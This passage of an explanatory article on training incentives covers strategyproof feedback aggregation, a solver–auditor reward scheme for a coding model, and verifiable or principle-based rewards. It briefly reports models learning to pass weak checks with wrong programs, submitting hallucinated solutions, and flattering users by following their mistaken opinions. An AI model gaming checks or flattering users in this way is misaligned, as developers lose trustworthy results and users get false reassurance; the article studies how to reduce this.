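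*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to the whole training process. The process is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other raters report. A relaxed version allows a small gain of up to ε. The goal is still a model that gives people the highest average benefit, and this goal can conflict with strategyproofness. In the warmth example, the median ignores how far the third person's wish is from the others', even when that person is honest.

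This protection matters most when raters care about the result, for instance when they represent groups with opposing political views. A contractor who will never use the model has little reason to exaggerate. Like the truth serum, the method cannot correct a rater who sincerely prefers a false answer.

### Rewarding a solver and an auditor

A developer can train a second model to catch the first one's mistakes instead of finding better raters. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its scheme on the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which offenders weigh what they would gain against the chance of being caught and the penalty. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, can flag the program by writing a test that it predicts the program will fail.

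The difficulty is that the auditor needs an incentive too. Let a be the chance of an audit and q the share of the solver's answers that are correct. In an invented example, an error gives the solver an extra 0.5 points if nobody notices it, but an audit that finds the error costs it 2 points. Errors therefore stop paying when

$$2a>0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>25\%$$

Suppose the auditor earns 1 point for catching an error, loses 0.2 for a false alarm and pays 0.1 for each audit. Its average profit per audit is

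$$(1-q)-0.2q-0.1=0.9-1.2q$$

which becomes negative once more than 75% of the answers are correct. As the solver improves, training therefore teaches the auditor to check less often, and errors become profitable again. Heavier penalties for errors don't solve this, because they also leave the auditor with fewer errors to catch. (The models need not plan any of this, since training simply makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.)

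Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. A controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while and measures the results on separate problems. It then favours the sets that worked best, while occasionally trying others. In measuring the results, the controller gives 1 point for a correct program that the auditor does not flag, 0.5 for an error that the auditor catches and 0.1 for declining to answer. It subtracts 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for an error that the auditor misses.

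The researchers tested the scheme on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the solver submitted an incorrect program 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% under a fixed reward for correctness. The scheme therefore reduced what the researchers call hallucinated solutions by about 32%. On problems closer to the training data, it reduced them by 52% compared with the best alternative.

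Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. The programs it submitted were more often correct, but it solved fewer problems than the version with a fixed reward. Under the researchers' scoring, it did worse overall on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model. They suggest that the balance between answering and declining didn't suit the new problems. The scheme also needs extra computing to write and run the auditor's tests, and the researchers trained each version only once.

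The experiment also relied on existing tests to decide which programs were correct. For medical advice or a political question, a developer would need another way to settle disputes between the solver and the auditor, such as a debate before a judge. An answer that persuades the judge could then escape the penalty, so the original problem would return at a later stage.

### Replacing the raters

A developer can also replace human preferences entirely with a verifiable reward or a language model that applies written principles. Someone's judgement still determines the reward in both cases.

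| Source of the reward | Tasks it suits | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | Mathematics, programming, questions with known answers, required formats | Whoever wrote the test or recorded the answer |
| Written principles | Tone, refusals, sensitive advice and other tasks with rules that people can state | The authors of the principles and the model that applies them |
| Raters' choices | Humour, clarity and other qualities that depend on people's reactions | The raters, within the company's instructions |

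Verifiable rewards offer the clearest protection against flattery, because pleasing the user does not increase an answer's reward. In the experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, rewarding correct answers made the model much less likely to follow a user's mistaken opinion. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favours false answers, the developer specified the check incorrectly.

A good check can be hard to specify, however, and a model can learn to pass a weak one with wrong programs, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A check also rewards only what it measures. In the auditor experiment, the fixed reward for correct programs left the rate of incorrect submissions almost unchanged, at about 61%, on the problems closest to the training data.

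Written principles cover more tasks. A developer can write "correct the user's factual mistakes kindly" and have a language model choose the answer that best follows this principle. The same principle applies to every comparison, while individual raters may forget it or interpret it differently. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods, because the bias they study comes from human preferences.

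But the judging model can apply the rule only if it can detect the user's mistake. If it lacks information about the kidney risk, it may choose the kinder answer and miss the error. The people who write the principles can also introduce their own bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with criteria that emphasised supportiveness.

A single answer may need all three sources. For the ibuprofen question, a developer could check the warning against a database of drug interactions, use a principle to discourage false reassurance, and ask patients whether they understood the advice. The developer would still have to decide how much each source counts. If patients' ratings counted for too much, a reassuring answer could score highest even though it failed the database check.
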